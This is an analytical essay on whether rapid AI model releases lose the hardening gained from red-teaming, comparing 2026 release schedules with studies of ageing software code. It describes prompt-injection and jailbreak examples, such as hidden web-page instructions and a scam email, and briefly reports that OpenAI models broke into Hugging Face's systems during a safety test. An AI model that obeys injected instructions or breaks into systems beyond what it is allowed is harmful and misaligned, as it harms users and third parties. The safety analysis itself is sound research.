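# Whether frequent AI model releases discard the gains of red-teaming

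## How AI models are attacked, repaired and replaced

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before others do. Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, red-team their models, fix the weaknesses they can, and release a successor weeks or months later. Hardening is the resistance to attack that a model gains from red-teaming and repair. In ordinary software, flaws in code that programmers keep and repair tend to surface less often as the code ages. Frequent model releases therefore raise the worry that each new model may discard the hardening of the one before it.

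Whether a new release discards the gains of red-teaming depends on which parts of the system the developer replaces. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and the result is called the base model. A base model can continue a document, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers may also add safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen what goes into the main model or comes out of it.

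### What red teams look for

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. A red team looks for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software or in a model that an attacker can use. Two kinds of attack recur with language models.

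A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a theatre's chatbot never to reveal the murderer in the current play. A visitor who gets the chatbot to name the murderer by wording a question in an unexpected way has jailbroken it. In serious cases, the forbidden answer concerns weapons or fraud.

In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material the model will read to make it act against its user. For example, a traveller asks an assistant to compare five hotels from their websites. One hotel has added a line to its page, invisible to human readers, telling AI assistants to rank it first, and the assistant does so. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a more harmful case, in which a scammer's email causes an assistant that summarises the inbox to pass on a malicious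 link. They attribute the weakness to language models' difficulty in distinguishing the system's instructions from the user's data. A model that very reliably refuses forbidden requests may still have this difficulty, so progress against jailbreaks does not necessarily make models more resistant to prompt injection.

Testers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. The rate depends on which attacks were tried and on the judge, human or automated, who decided what counted as success. A model will look strong against attacks that its developer has already trained it to resist. A low rate per attempt can also mislead when attackers can try as often as they like. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 2% per attempt, fifty attempts give about a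 64% chance of getting through, and halving the rate to 1% only lowers that to about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers drop what fails and vary what nearly worked.

### What happens to a finding

The red teamer first logs the attack. Microsoft's scheme records the system under attack, the kind of person the tester was imitating, the techniques used, the steps to reproduce the attack, the weakness it exploited and the harm it could cause. The steps to reproduce the attack stay useful the longest, because they let somebody run it again on a later model.

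The red team then usually passes its finding to another team. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the repairs. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divides the work similarly. According to its model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) (a model card is a developer's description of how it built and tested a model), specialists outside the development team do the manual red-teaming and feed "high-level findings" back to the model team. That phrase suggests summaries more than complete records, so some of the detail may stay with the people who ran the attacks.

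A developer can respond to a successful attack in several ways, and may use all of them for a single finding. It can turn the attack into training examples by pairing it, and variations on it, with the response the model should have given. Some developers also use automated attackers to produce such examples in bulk. The developer can also add a filter rule so that a safety classifier catches the pattern, without changing the main model. Finally, it can keep the attack as a test to run on every later version. In the theatre's case, the developer would add the visitor's question to the post-training data with a polite refusal, train the classifier to block any reply that names the murderer, and add the question to its tests.

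After a repair, testers need to do more than repeat the original attack, because a model can learn to refuse one wording and still comply with another, and because a heavy-handed repair also makes it refuse harmless requests. Google DeepMind measured both safety and unjustified refusals when it compared Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.6 Flash. On automated evaluations, the newer model did worse by 1.17 percentage points on text safety, better by 0.48 points on safety across languages, and worse by 0.84 points on unjustified refusals. Either loss might be a regression, meaning that the new version does worse at something the previous version did well, but differences this small are hard to interpret, even for the developer. Google DeepMind reviewed the flagged answers by hand and attributed the losses overwhelmingly to false alarms or to lapses that were not egregious, and its human red-teamers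 saw similar or improved safety.

### What a replacement changes

A newly trained base model has new weights, so it does not inherit any resistance to attacks the old model had, and the developer has to repeat post-training. The developer can reuse the training examples that produced that resistance, but has to test how well they work on the new model.

Safety classifiers are separate from the model, so they can keep screening its successor, though they may need adjustment if the successor writes differently or handles new kinds of input. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Since a developer can change the safeguards around a model without replacing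 it, it can presumably also keep many of those safeguards when it releases a new model.

Stored attacks and tests survive a model's replacement unless somebody deletes them. Staff knowledge of attacks also survives, but a company can lose it when staff leave, even if it doesn't replace a model. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described a spate of departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, including that of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

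Releases differ in how much of the model they replace. A point release, which the developer presents as an update of the last version (such as 5.1 after 5), may well keep the base model and change only the post-training. Some of the old resistance could then carry over in the weights. The version number alone does not show whether the base model changed, because it is a product label that the developer chooses.

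Google is fairly open about whether a new model is built on an earlier one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes that model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", which makes it newly trained. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) names Gemini 3 Pro as the basis of 3.1 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) names Gemini 3 Flash as the basis of 3.5 Flash. Traces of the original model can remain several versions later. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google built on 3.6 Flash, has knowledge up to March 2026 in some domains, but in others its knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family.

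Even so, "based on" does not specify how one model was made from another. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces 3.5 Flash back through 3 Flash to 3 Pro, and notes that Google did not disclose the training methods. Flash models are fast and cheap, while Pro models are large, so Google probably did not make 3 Flash just by training 3 Pro's weights further. We cannot tell from the label how much resistance to attack such a step preserves.

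Anthropic's *Release notes* describe Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 as upgrades and do not specify the base model of any release. The company also calls Fable 5.2 an upgrade, a word that could refer to a new base model or to further training of an existing one. The version number of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 suggests a point release of GPT-6 but doesn't show how the model was trained. The European Union requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a standard template that has a line for "model dependencies". Google used that line in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) to state that Gemma 4, its family of downloadable models, does not derive from an earlier model.

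### What "reset" can mean

The claim that a new release resets red-teaming could mean that the new model lacks the old one's resistance to attacks, that the developer's knowledge of attacks no longer applies, or that earlier test results are no longer valid. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

A model's resistance to attack depends on its weights and on any filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A tester can check whether a replacement has reset that resistance by running the same attacks on the old and new versions, scoring both with the same judge, and comparing the success rates. The resistance is most at risk when the replacement uses a newly trained base model.

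When a developer replaces a model, it keeps what it has learned in its logs, training examples, stored tests and staff's memories, but this knowledge can become less relevant. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model can be safe from certain attacks only because it is not capable enough to follow them, and that better instruction-following, which makes a model more useful, may also make it easier to jailbreak. A more capable successor may therefore be open to attacks that the developer didn't store because they had never worked before.

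Earlier test results lose their validity most easily, because each result describes only the model tested. Strictly, any change to the weights calls for new tests, but developers do not always rerun the full set. The frontier safety section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers the most dangerous capabilities, refers to an evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. That is reasonable if Flash, the smaller model, can do nothing dangerous that Pro cannot, but it is an inference about Flash, not a measurement. Fortune reported in 2025 that Google would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family", and quoted a critic who objected that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the original model.

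Safety evaluations also change between releases. Google DeepMind used improved evaluations to compute the safety scores for Gemini 3.7 Flash and warned that the scores are not directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. The new evaluations may be better tests, but outsiders no longer have a comparable series of scores to show whether resistance to attack rose or fell over a year of releases.

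### The pace in 2026

Anthropic gives launch dates in its release notes. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the documentation, which can come out after the launch. The card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October, but Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, covered the model on 30 September. For OpenAI, The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026), a trade blog post, places the release of GPT-6 Astra within 72 hours of Claude Fable 5.1's, and Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

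| Product line | Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the line's previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | GPT-6 Astra | early September | – |
| OpenAI GPT | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | by 17 November | about 75 |
| Anthropic Opus | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 73 |
| Anthropic Opus | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 70 |
| Anthropic Opus | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 |
| Anthropic Opus | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 |
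| Anthropic Opus | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 |
| Anthropic Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | – |
| Anthropic Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 133 |
| Anthropic Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 90 |
| Anthropic Haiku | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 357 |
| Anthropic Fable | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | – |
| Anthropic Fable | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Anthropic Fable | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |
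| Google Gemini Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 93 |
| Google Gemini Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 153 |
| Google Gemini Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | 63 |
| Google Gemini Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 23 |
| Google Gemini Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 20 |
| Google Gemini 4 | Argon | 30 September | – |
| Google Gemini 4 | Hydrogen and Carbon | between Argon and Neon | – |
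| Google Gemini 4 | Neon | 18 November | 49 after Argon |

Most of the intervals are six weeks to three months long. Google has recently been the fastest. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) counted the Flash releases from May to September, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counted four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. But Google's pace was uneven. It had promised a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June and had still not released it in early September.

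Companies do not always withdraw a model as soon as they release its successor. Anthropic removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from its Claude app only in January 2026, seven weeks after Opus 4.5 became available. By contrast, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that Google left Argon out of the chart of Gemini 4 models it published with Neon, when Argon was seven weeks old. A model's age can also overstate its exposure to attackers. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch and restored it on 1 July, so nobody outside the company could use the model for 19 of its 84 days as the newest Fable.

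Gemini 4 shows that a new base model can also arrive quickly. Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that it was still in pre-training, the stage that produces the base model, in July 2026. If Argon came from that run, Google had roughly ten weeks at most to finish pre-training, carry out post-training and test the result. Testers can gain somewhat more time by starting on unfinished versions, but those results may not hold for the finished model, just as results on a predecessor may not.

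### Time and access for testing

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, has linked shorter release cycles to difficulties in safety work. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), a WIRED report of 10 July, quotes a staff memo in which Chen explained a reorganisation of the safety teams. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had "come down greatly", and that the company therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen was describing coordination between teams and did not say that repairs were getting lost, but findings that must pass from the red team to the product team and then into training data are easily lost when coordination is poor.

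The same month, some outside testers told Axios that they get far less time with a model before its release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share a single, rate-limited connection to the model with other testers and hit its usage cap before finishing a thorough evaluation. A good test can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would mean buying details of unpublished software vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

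These accounts come from a few testers and mostly concern dangerous capabilities, not resistance to jailbreaks. Still, a shorter testing window limits any kind of attack that takes skill and patience. It also limits hardening, apart from any effect of replacing models, because a developer can't repair a weakness that nobody had time to find before release, or pass that repair on to the next model.

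Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, attributed testers' short windows and limited access more to the voluntary nature of the arrangement than to release schedules. Companies choose whether to grant access, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that outside testing should take place during training, because a misaligned model can already do harm then or during internal tests. The week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

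## The view that replacement discards hardening, and the evidence from ageing code

The argument from ordinary software to frequent model releases has three premises:

1. When programmers keep a piece of code and repair the vulnerabilities that people find in it, fewer remain, and attackers take longer to find the next one.
2. A model that replaces another is mostly new.
3. The repairs to the old model were in the part that the developer replaced.

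The new model therefore lacks those repairs, and a developer who replaces its models every few months never builds up much hardening. The argument also assumes that repairs leave fewer weaknesses in a model, as they may in a program. Studies of software cannot settle that, but they can test the first premise and show how much code a project can replace before it loses the benefit.

Several people have made part of this case about language models. The GDELT Project's *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* explicitly compares them with software (RLHF is a common method of post-training). The project, which monitors news media around the world, reports biased answers to the companies behind the models. It finds that a company often corrects the exact case quickly, but that a slightly different wording brings the same bias back. In theory, models should become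 less biased as people find and patch flaws, just as software becomes more secure. Instead, the project writes, "fixing one issue often undoes fixes for other issues". This could happen even if the company never released a new model.

Zang, an engineer at Promptfoo, comes closer to the argument about replacement in *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*. Promptfoo makes tools for testing AI applications, and one of its customers moved an agent, a model that can use tools and take actions, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. In Promptfoo's tests, the agent's resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71%. Zang attributes the drop to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally, including injected ones. This is a single case from a company that sells such tests, but wider comparisons also show losses. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous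 AI Agents* (2025) reports that the newer model did worse than its predecessor on the same 40 scenarios in four of nine product families. Such results show that a successor can be less safe, but not that lost repairs are the reason, since a new model can also have new weaknesses.

### OpenBSD over seven and a half years

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested the first premise on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They chose a careful project because if even OpenBSD did not improve with age, less careful projects presumably would not either. A good result for OpenBSD, however, is weak evidence about neglected software.

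The study covers fifteen versions of OpenBSD, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998, and ends in November 2005. Ozment and Schechter collected vulnerability reports from OpenBSD's security page and four public databases. For each vulnerability, they searched old source code by hand to find the version in which it first appeared. They called a vulnerability foundational if version 2.3 already contained it. This separates flaws in the old code, whose number can only fall as developers fix them, from flaws that later code introduced.

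Of the 140 vulnerabilities in the study, 87 (62%) were foundational. Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. (These add up to 86, one fewer than the total given elsewhere in the paper.) The 95% confidence intervals for the two counts, 43.1 to 72.9 and 17.6 to 38.4, don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

The improvement was slow. Half of the foundational vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to find, and that figure is a minimum because flaws still undiscovered will have gone unnoticed for longer. Ozment and Schechter also applied a Laplace test, which checks whether the gaps between events are growing. It gave some evidence of a decline in the rate of discovery by the end of the fourth year, but the decline was statistically significant only by the end of the sixth. An earlier analysis by Ozment,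 *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used less data and showed an earlier and faster decline. Ozment has since added a note telling readers to use the later results.

To estimate how many flaws were left, the two researchers tried seven reliability growth models, which engineers use to predict how often a product will fail as people remove its faults. Only one model both fitted the data and predicted the next report acceptably well. By its estimate, people were finding a foundational vulnerability about every 20 days at the start of the study and about every 42 days at the end, by which time they had found 67.6% of them. If the 87 vulnerabilities found were 67.6% of the total, about 42 of the original 129 or so remained after seven and a half years of repair. OpenBSD's developers had also audited the code extensively before version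 2.2 and quietly repaired numerous flaws, so the easiest ones were probably gone before the count began.

### A contrary result, and the problem of effort

Two years earlier, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had looked for the same kind of decline and failed to find it. Rescorla wanted to know whether the large effort spent finding vulnerabilities makes software safer. If it does, fewer should remain over time and discoveries should slow. Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to study one release each of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each had between 39 and 111 recorded vulnerabilities.

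Rescorla fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the rate of vulnerability discovery in the four operating systems, and neither showed a significant decline for any of them. Ozment and Schechter describe his result as no decline for Windows, Solaris and FreeBSD. Their exception is an older Red Hat release, 6.2, for which they say Rescorla had noted confounding factors. Rescorla then grouped vulnerabilities from many programs by the year they entered the code, and found a clear decline for 1999 but not for 1997, 1998 or 2000. On the most favourable reading, the supply of vulnerabilities had a half-life of about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion at all.

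If Rescorla's result holds generally, the argument about model releases fails because its first premise is false. Years of repair would hardly harden a program, so a developer would lose little hardening by replacing it.

Ozment and Schechter blame the data, because ICAT may not record that older versions of a program share a vulnerability, which makes the vulnerability look younger than it is. Rescorla knew about this error and argued that it should make the supply of vulnerabilities appear to shrink faster. It therefore does not readily explain a failure to find any decline, though unreliable dates can obscure a trend.

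A better explanation for two of the four systems is that Rescorla observed them too briefly. FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0 were only about three years old when the data end. After three years, the Laplace test had not detected a decline in OpenBSD either. But Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1 had been out for nearly seven years and showed no decline. Perhaps their makers removed flaws less thoroughly than OpenBSD's did, or people kept searching them harder.

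Neither paper can separate these possibilities, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people were searching, for how long, or how skilled they were. Ozment and Schechter warn that a proper measure of how hard flaws are to find would have to adjust for this effort. Rescorla notes that interest in a program tends to fade, which looks just like improving security. The fall from 58 reports to 28 could therefore mean that OpenBSD's old code had fewer flaws left, or that people had lost interest in looking for them.

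In the OpenBSD data, people found 22 vulnerabilities in code newer than version 2.3 during the first eight versions and 31 during the last seven, so they had not stopped searching OpenBSD. This makes a general loss of interest less likely. It doesn't rule out boredom with the old code, because there was more of the newer code by then and searchers may have moved to it.

The effort that goes into finding flaws can also rise suddenly. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) examined what happened when fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with unexpected inputs, came into wide use around 2016. They expected a burst of discoveries of very old flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and then a drop in the age of the flaws that people fixed, but the age did not drop. Fuzzers were still finding flaws more than 13 years old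 in a part of the kernel that people had already fuzzed extensively, and AI tools now find old flaws too. A period with few discoveries in old code may therefore partly reflect the limits of the tools of the time.

### Half-life

The speed at which repairs harden a program is easiest to picture as a half-life, the time it takes for half of the remaining flaws to be gone. If the half-life is *h* years, the share of the original flaws that remain after *t* years is

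0.5^(*t*/*h*).

Suppose that *h* is 2.6 years, the median lifetime of the foundational vulnerabilities in OpenBSD. Then 87.5% of the flaws remain after six months (0.5^(0.5/2.6) = 0.875), and 13.5% remain after seven and a half years, the length of the OpenBSD study. A team that rewrote such a program from scratch every six months would therefore remove only about an eighth of each version's flaws before replacing it, while a team that kept the same code for the length of the study would remove about 86% of them.

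The calculation is only an illustration, because an exponential curve did not fit OpenBSD. Under a constant half-life, discoveries should be most frequent at the start and then decline. OpenBSD's developers and users found only 5 foundational vulnerabilities in the first six months, but 12 in each of the fifth and sixth six-month periods. The figure of 2.6 years is also too short to be the half-life of all the flaws, because it is the median for the 87 that people found. If there were about 129, people had found half of them between four and four and a half years after version 2.3. The reliability model therefore leaves about 32% of the flaws undiscovered at the end, more than twice the share in the illustration.

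The exponential curve fits much better for a larger set of programs. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied 5,914 vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium, the browser code behind Google Chrome. They estimated when each flaw entered the code by tracing the lines changed by its repair back to earlier edits. When tested on 1,171 vulnerabilities of known origin, this method overestimated lifetimes by 117 days on average; individual errors were large but mostly cancelled out. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, a little over four years, and an exponential curve with that mean fitted all but the oldest 2% of flaws well. Its half-life is 1,041 days, or about 2.9 years. Mean lifetimes varied widely between projects, from 758 days for Chromium to 3,169 for Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

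### Does old code become safer?

A long record of repairs does not by itself show that old code has become safer. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes of flaws have been rising by about 43 days a year across all projects. This could happen if programmers were fixing flaws faster than they introduced them, because the flaws left to find would be mostly old. But that should also change the shape of the distribution of lifetimes, which remained exponential as its mean rose. The researchers therefore think it more likely that programmers introduce flaws at least as fast as they fix them, and that the flaws are getting older because the code is.

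Alexopoulos and colleagues support the first premise by comparing the age of the flaws with the age of the surrounding code. If age made no difference, the flaws people fix would be about as old as the code in general. They are younger, and in some projects, including Chromium, the gap has been widening. The researchers take this as a sign that parts of the code mature, meaning people stop finding vulnerabilities there. They consider the objection that nobody is looking at the oldest parts, but doubt that vulnerability hunters treat old code and even older code very differently. On this reading, the oldest parts of a program can grow safer even if its total number of flaws does not fall, because programmers keep adding new ones.

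In a 2024 article on Android, Google's security team calculated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The team derived this range from the average lifetime of vulnerabilities, rather than by counting flaws in old and new code. It assumed exponential decay, under which the density of flaws falls by a factor of e^(*t*/*L*) after *t* years, where *L* is the mean lifetime of a flaw. The lower figure uses the mean of about 4.1 years from Alexopoulos and colleagues. The higher figure uses lifetimes from Android and Chromium and corresponds to a mean of 2.5 years.

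This calculation probably overstates the effect of age. Flaws are young partly because much of the code is new, but the calculation counts repair as the only reason. Google had also reported in 2021 that the density of one class of flaw in Android fell as the code aged, so the direction of the effect does not depend on the formula.

That class consists of memory safety vulnerabilities, in which a program reads or writes computer memory it should not. Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in programming languages that prevent most such errors. It left most of the old code in place and kept repairing it. By 2024, most of Android's code was still in the older languages, yet memory safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24%, and their number had fallen too. This is what one would expect if repairs were reducing the flaws left in the old code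 and the new code was adding few. Other protections the team introduced over the same period may have contributed.

### Share replaced and number of releases

OpenBSD released a new version about every six months, and the version in use at the end of the study had fourteen predecessors. These releases did not discard the earlier hardening, because each version kept nearly all of the code from the one before. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since version 2.3. The true share was probably higher, since the comparison counted a line as new even if a programmer had only renamed a variable in it. In the part of the kernel with the most vulnerabilities, 15 of the 17 reported were foundational. Many of the flaws were in old code that OpenBSD still used, so repairs to that code carried over into later versions.

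A little algebra separates the effect of the share replaced from that of the number of releases. Let *s* be the share of a new version's lines that are new or changed, and *r* the share of flaws in the kept lines that survive from one release to the next. Set the density of flaws in brand-new code at 1, and assume that new code is always equally flawed. If a version has density *D* at its release, the next one starts with *s* + (1 − *s*)*rD*. After many releases the density settles where these two are equal, at

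*D* = *s* / (1 − (1 − *s*)*r*).

The table uses a half-life of 2.6 years. The first row is close to OpenBSD's schedule, since fourteen releases that each change 3.5% of the lines leave 61% untouched.

| Time between releases | New or changed lines in each release | Density of flaws just after a release | Density just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3.5% | 23% | 20% |
| One month | 0.6% | 22% | 21% |
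| Six months | 10% | 47% | 41% |
| Six months | 50% | 89% | 78% |
| Six months | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 70 days | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Five years | 100% | 100% | 26% |

The first two rows have the same yearly rate of code replacement, and releasing six times as often makes almost no difference. Raising the share replaced from 3.5% to 50% without changing the release schedule makes the program about four times as flawed. Frequency matters much only in the last three rows, where every release replaces all the code, so people have only the time between releases to repair it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were released 70 days apart in 2026. With OpenBSD's half-life and complete replacement, people would find only a twentieth of the flaws in that time.

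The percentages should not be applied to AI, because nobody has measured a half-life for a language model's weaknesses, and red teams may find them much faster than people found flaws in OpenBSD. The table also leaves out the honeymoon period, the time between a release and the first vulnerability reported in it, which might make new code safer for a while than its flaws suggest.

Firefox is a real case of rapid release, with a new version every six weeks. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, from 1998 to 2020, and added nine years of Firefox. They collected 263 vulnerabilities from 44 releases of OpenBSD and 1,630 from 72 releases of Firefox. For each release, they calculated the number of vulnerabilities per line of code, both for the whole program and separately for inherited and new code.

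The overall density fell over time in both programs. In OpenBSD it fell with almost every release, and the density in inherited code fell in much the same way, because most of each release came from the one before. Part of this fall is an artefact, because people have had less time to find the flaws in recent releases. Half of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities lasted more than 477 days and a tenth lasted more than seven years, so the figures for the last several years are the least certain. The decline across earlier releases is harder to attribute to this artefact, because people have had a decade or more to search them.

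Firefox also grew safer, despite releasing about four times as often as OpenBSD, though it still had nearly ten times as many flaws per line. Shi and colleagues suggest that the six-week cycle may help explain why people found more than 91% of Firefox's vulnerabilities only several releases later. But the comparison is weak evidence of how rapid releases affect security, because a browser constantly handles untrusted content and attracts far more attackers and researchers than OpenBSD does. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that compared Firefox before and after it adopted the rapid cycle and found that the change did not necessarily bring more vulnerabilities.

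### Whether new code learns from old repairs

None of these studies follows a program that its makers threw away and rewrote. They show what a project gains by keeping its code, and the loss from replacing all of it is inferred from that. The inference depends on how flawed the new code is. If programmers learned enough from past flaws to write much better code, they could replace an old program and lose nothing.

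The evidence on ordinary new code is discouraging. Over 22 years, the density of flaws in OpenBSD's inherited code fell, while the density in its new code rose and fell without steady improvement. Shi and colleagues conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors, even on a project with two decades of recorded mistakes to learn from. The earlier study had similar results. By its end, people had found 8.6 vulnerabilities per million lines in the foundational code, compared with 33 and 21.8 per million in the code that came with the next two versions. Ozment and Schechter suspect that the figure of 33 is higher partly because that code included security features that vulnerability hunters like to examine. They also found no significant correlation between how much code a version changed and how many vulnerabilities came with it.

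This supports the view that replacement discards hardening. OpenBSD's developers kept their records, experience and habits, which is roughly what an AI company keeps when it replaces a model. But the gains were in the code they had repaired, and their new code did not get steadily safer.

A change of method can outweigh the advantage of older code. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares Android's code in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, with its code in the older languages C and C++. The C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory safety vulnerabilities per million lines. The Android team has found one in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, and fixed it before release. An estimate from a single flaw is very uncertain, and Rust doesn't prevent many other kinds of vulnerability. But the gap is far too large for ageing to close. At the faster of Google's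 two rates of decay, C++ code would need about 17 years of finding and fixing vulnerabilities to become a thousand times safer.

A team that replaced old C++ with Rust would lose years of repairs but still have much better memory safety. The Android team avoided that loss by keeping the old code and using Rust only for new code. The developer of a new base model can't keep the hardened parts of the old weights and train only the rest from scratch. Whether the new model is safer then depends on whether its training improves on the old training as Rust improved on C++, or whether the model is more like new code written in the same language.

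### How much of a model a release replaces

The second premise is plausible for a newly trained base model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's downloadable Gemma models and found that only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that drew harmful content from one generation also did so from another. Each generation's weaknesses seem to be largely its own, as one would expect if little carries over.

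The software studies offer no ready way to measure how much hardening survives a point release. Unchanged lines of code usually behave as they did before, so counting them gives a fair idea of how much hardening a program has kept. But a model's weights work together, and further training can shift all of them slightly. Even a small amount of training can undo much of the hardening. Zang cites a demonstration in which researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 3 models within minutes. The model was still largely the same by any count of what had changed, but it had lost its hardening.

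It makes more sense to count changes in behaviour. A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper on how companies should manage updates to the language models they rent, cites evidence that an update can cause negative flips even as the average score improves. If a new version blocks fifty attacks that used to work but lets through thirty that the old version had learned to block, its attack success rate falls even though it has lost thirty repairs. A developer who looks only at the rate will record an improvement. Finding the lost repairs requires keeping the old attacks and comparing how the two versions handle each one.

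*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) gives evidence of such losses in models that classify images. After an update, a model could be fooled by adversarial examples (images altered to make it misread them) that its predecessor had withstood, even when the new model was more robust overall. The researchers then trained the updated model with an extra constraint to stay robust on the examples that the old model had classified correctly. This reduced these new failures more than the competing methods they tried. For these image models, how many repairs survived an update therefore depended partly on whether the developer trained the new version to keep them.

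## The view that a new release starts with an advantage over attackers

An attacker who has spent months studying one version of a program has to learn what changed in the next. Until then, even a badly flawed program may be fairly safe, because nobody has found its flaws. Someone who holds this view can accept that a new release loses old repairs and still favour frequent releases, because each one makes attackers start again.

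The main evidence comes from ordinary software. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. Using reports from 1999 to early 2008, they compared each release date with the dates when exploitable vulnerabilities in that release first became public.

### The honeymoon after a release

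Users and programmers find ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, and the rate drops as programmers fix the obvious ones. If vulnerabilities followed the same pattern, the first would turn up quickly and each later one would take longer. Clark and colleagues found the opposite in most releases. They measured it with the honeymoon ratio:

honeymoon ratio = (days from release to first vulnerability) / (days from first to second vulnerability).

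Suppose a company releases a program on 1 January, and somebody reports the first vulnerability on 11 April and the second on 31 May. The honeymoon lasted 100 days and the gap between the two reports was 50 days, so the ratio of the honeymoon to the gap is 2. Any ratio above 1 counts as a positive honeymoon.

The ratio was above 1 in 431 of the 700 releases (62%). The median ratio was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases, and the median honeymoon lasted 110 days. If people found vulnerabilities at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second about half the time, so 62% is moderately high. The median ratio is less reliable, because Clark and colleagues also give medians of 1.23 for open-source programs and 1.48 for closed-source ones, and the overall median should lie between those two. The 21 releases in neither group are probably too few to explain the discrepancy.

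Still, 110 days is longer than most intervals between AI model releases in 2026. If models had honeymoons this long, a developer could often replace a model before anybody broke it.

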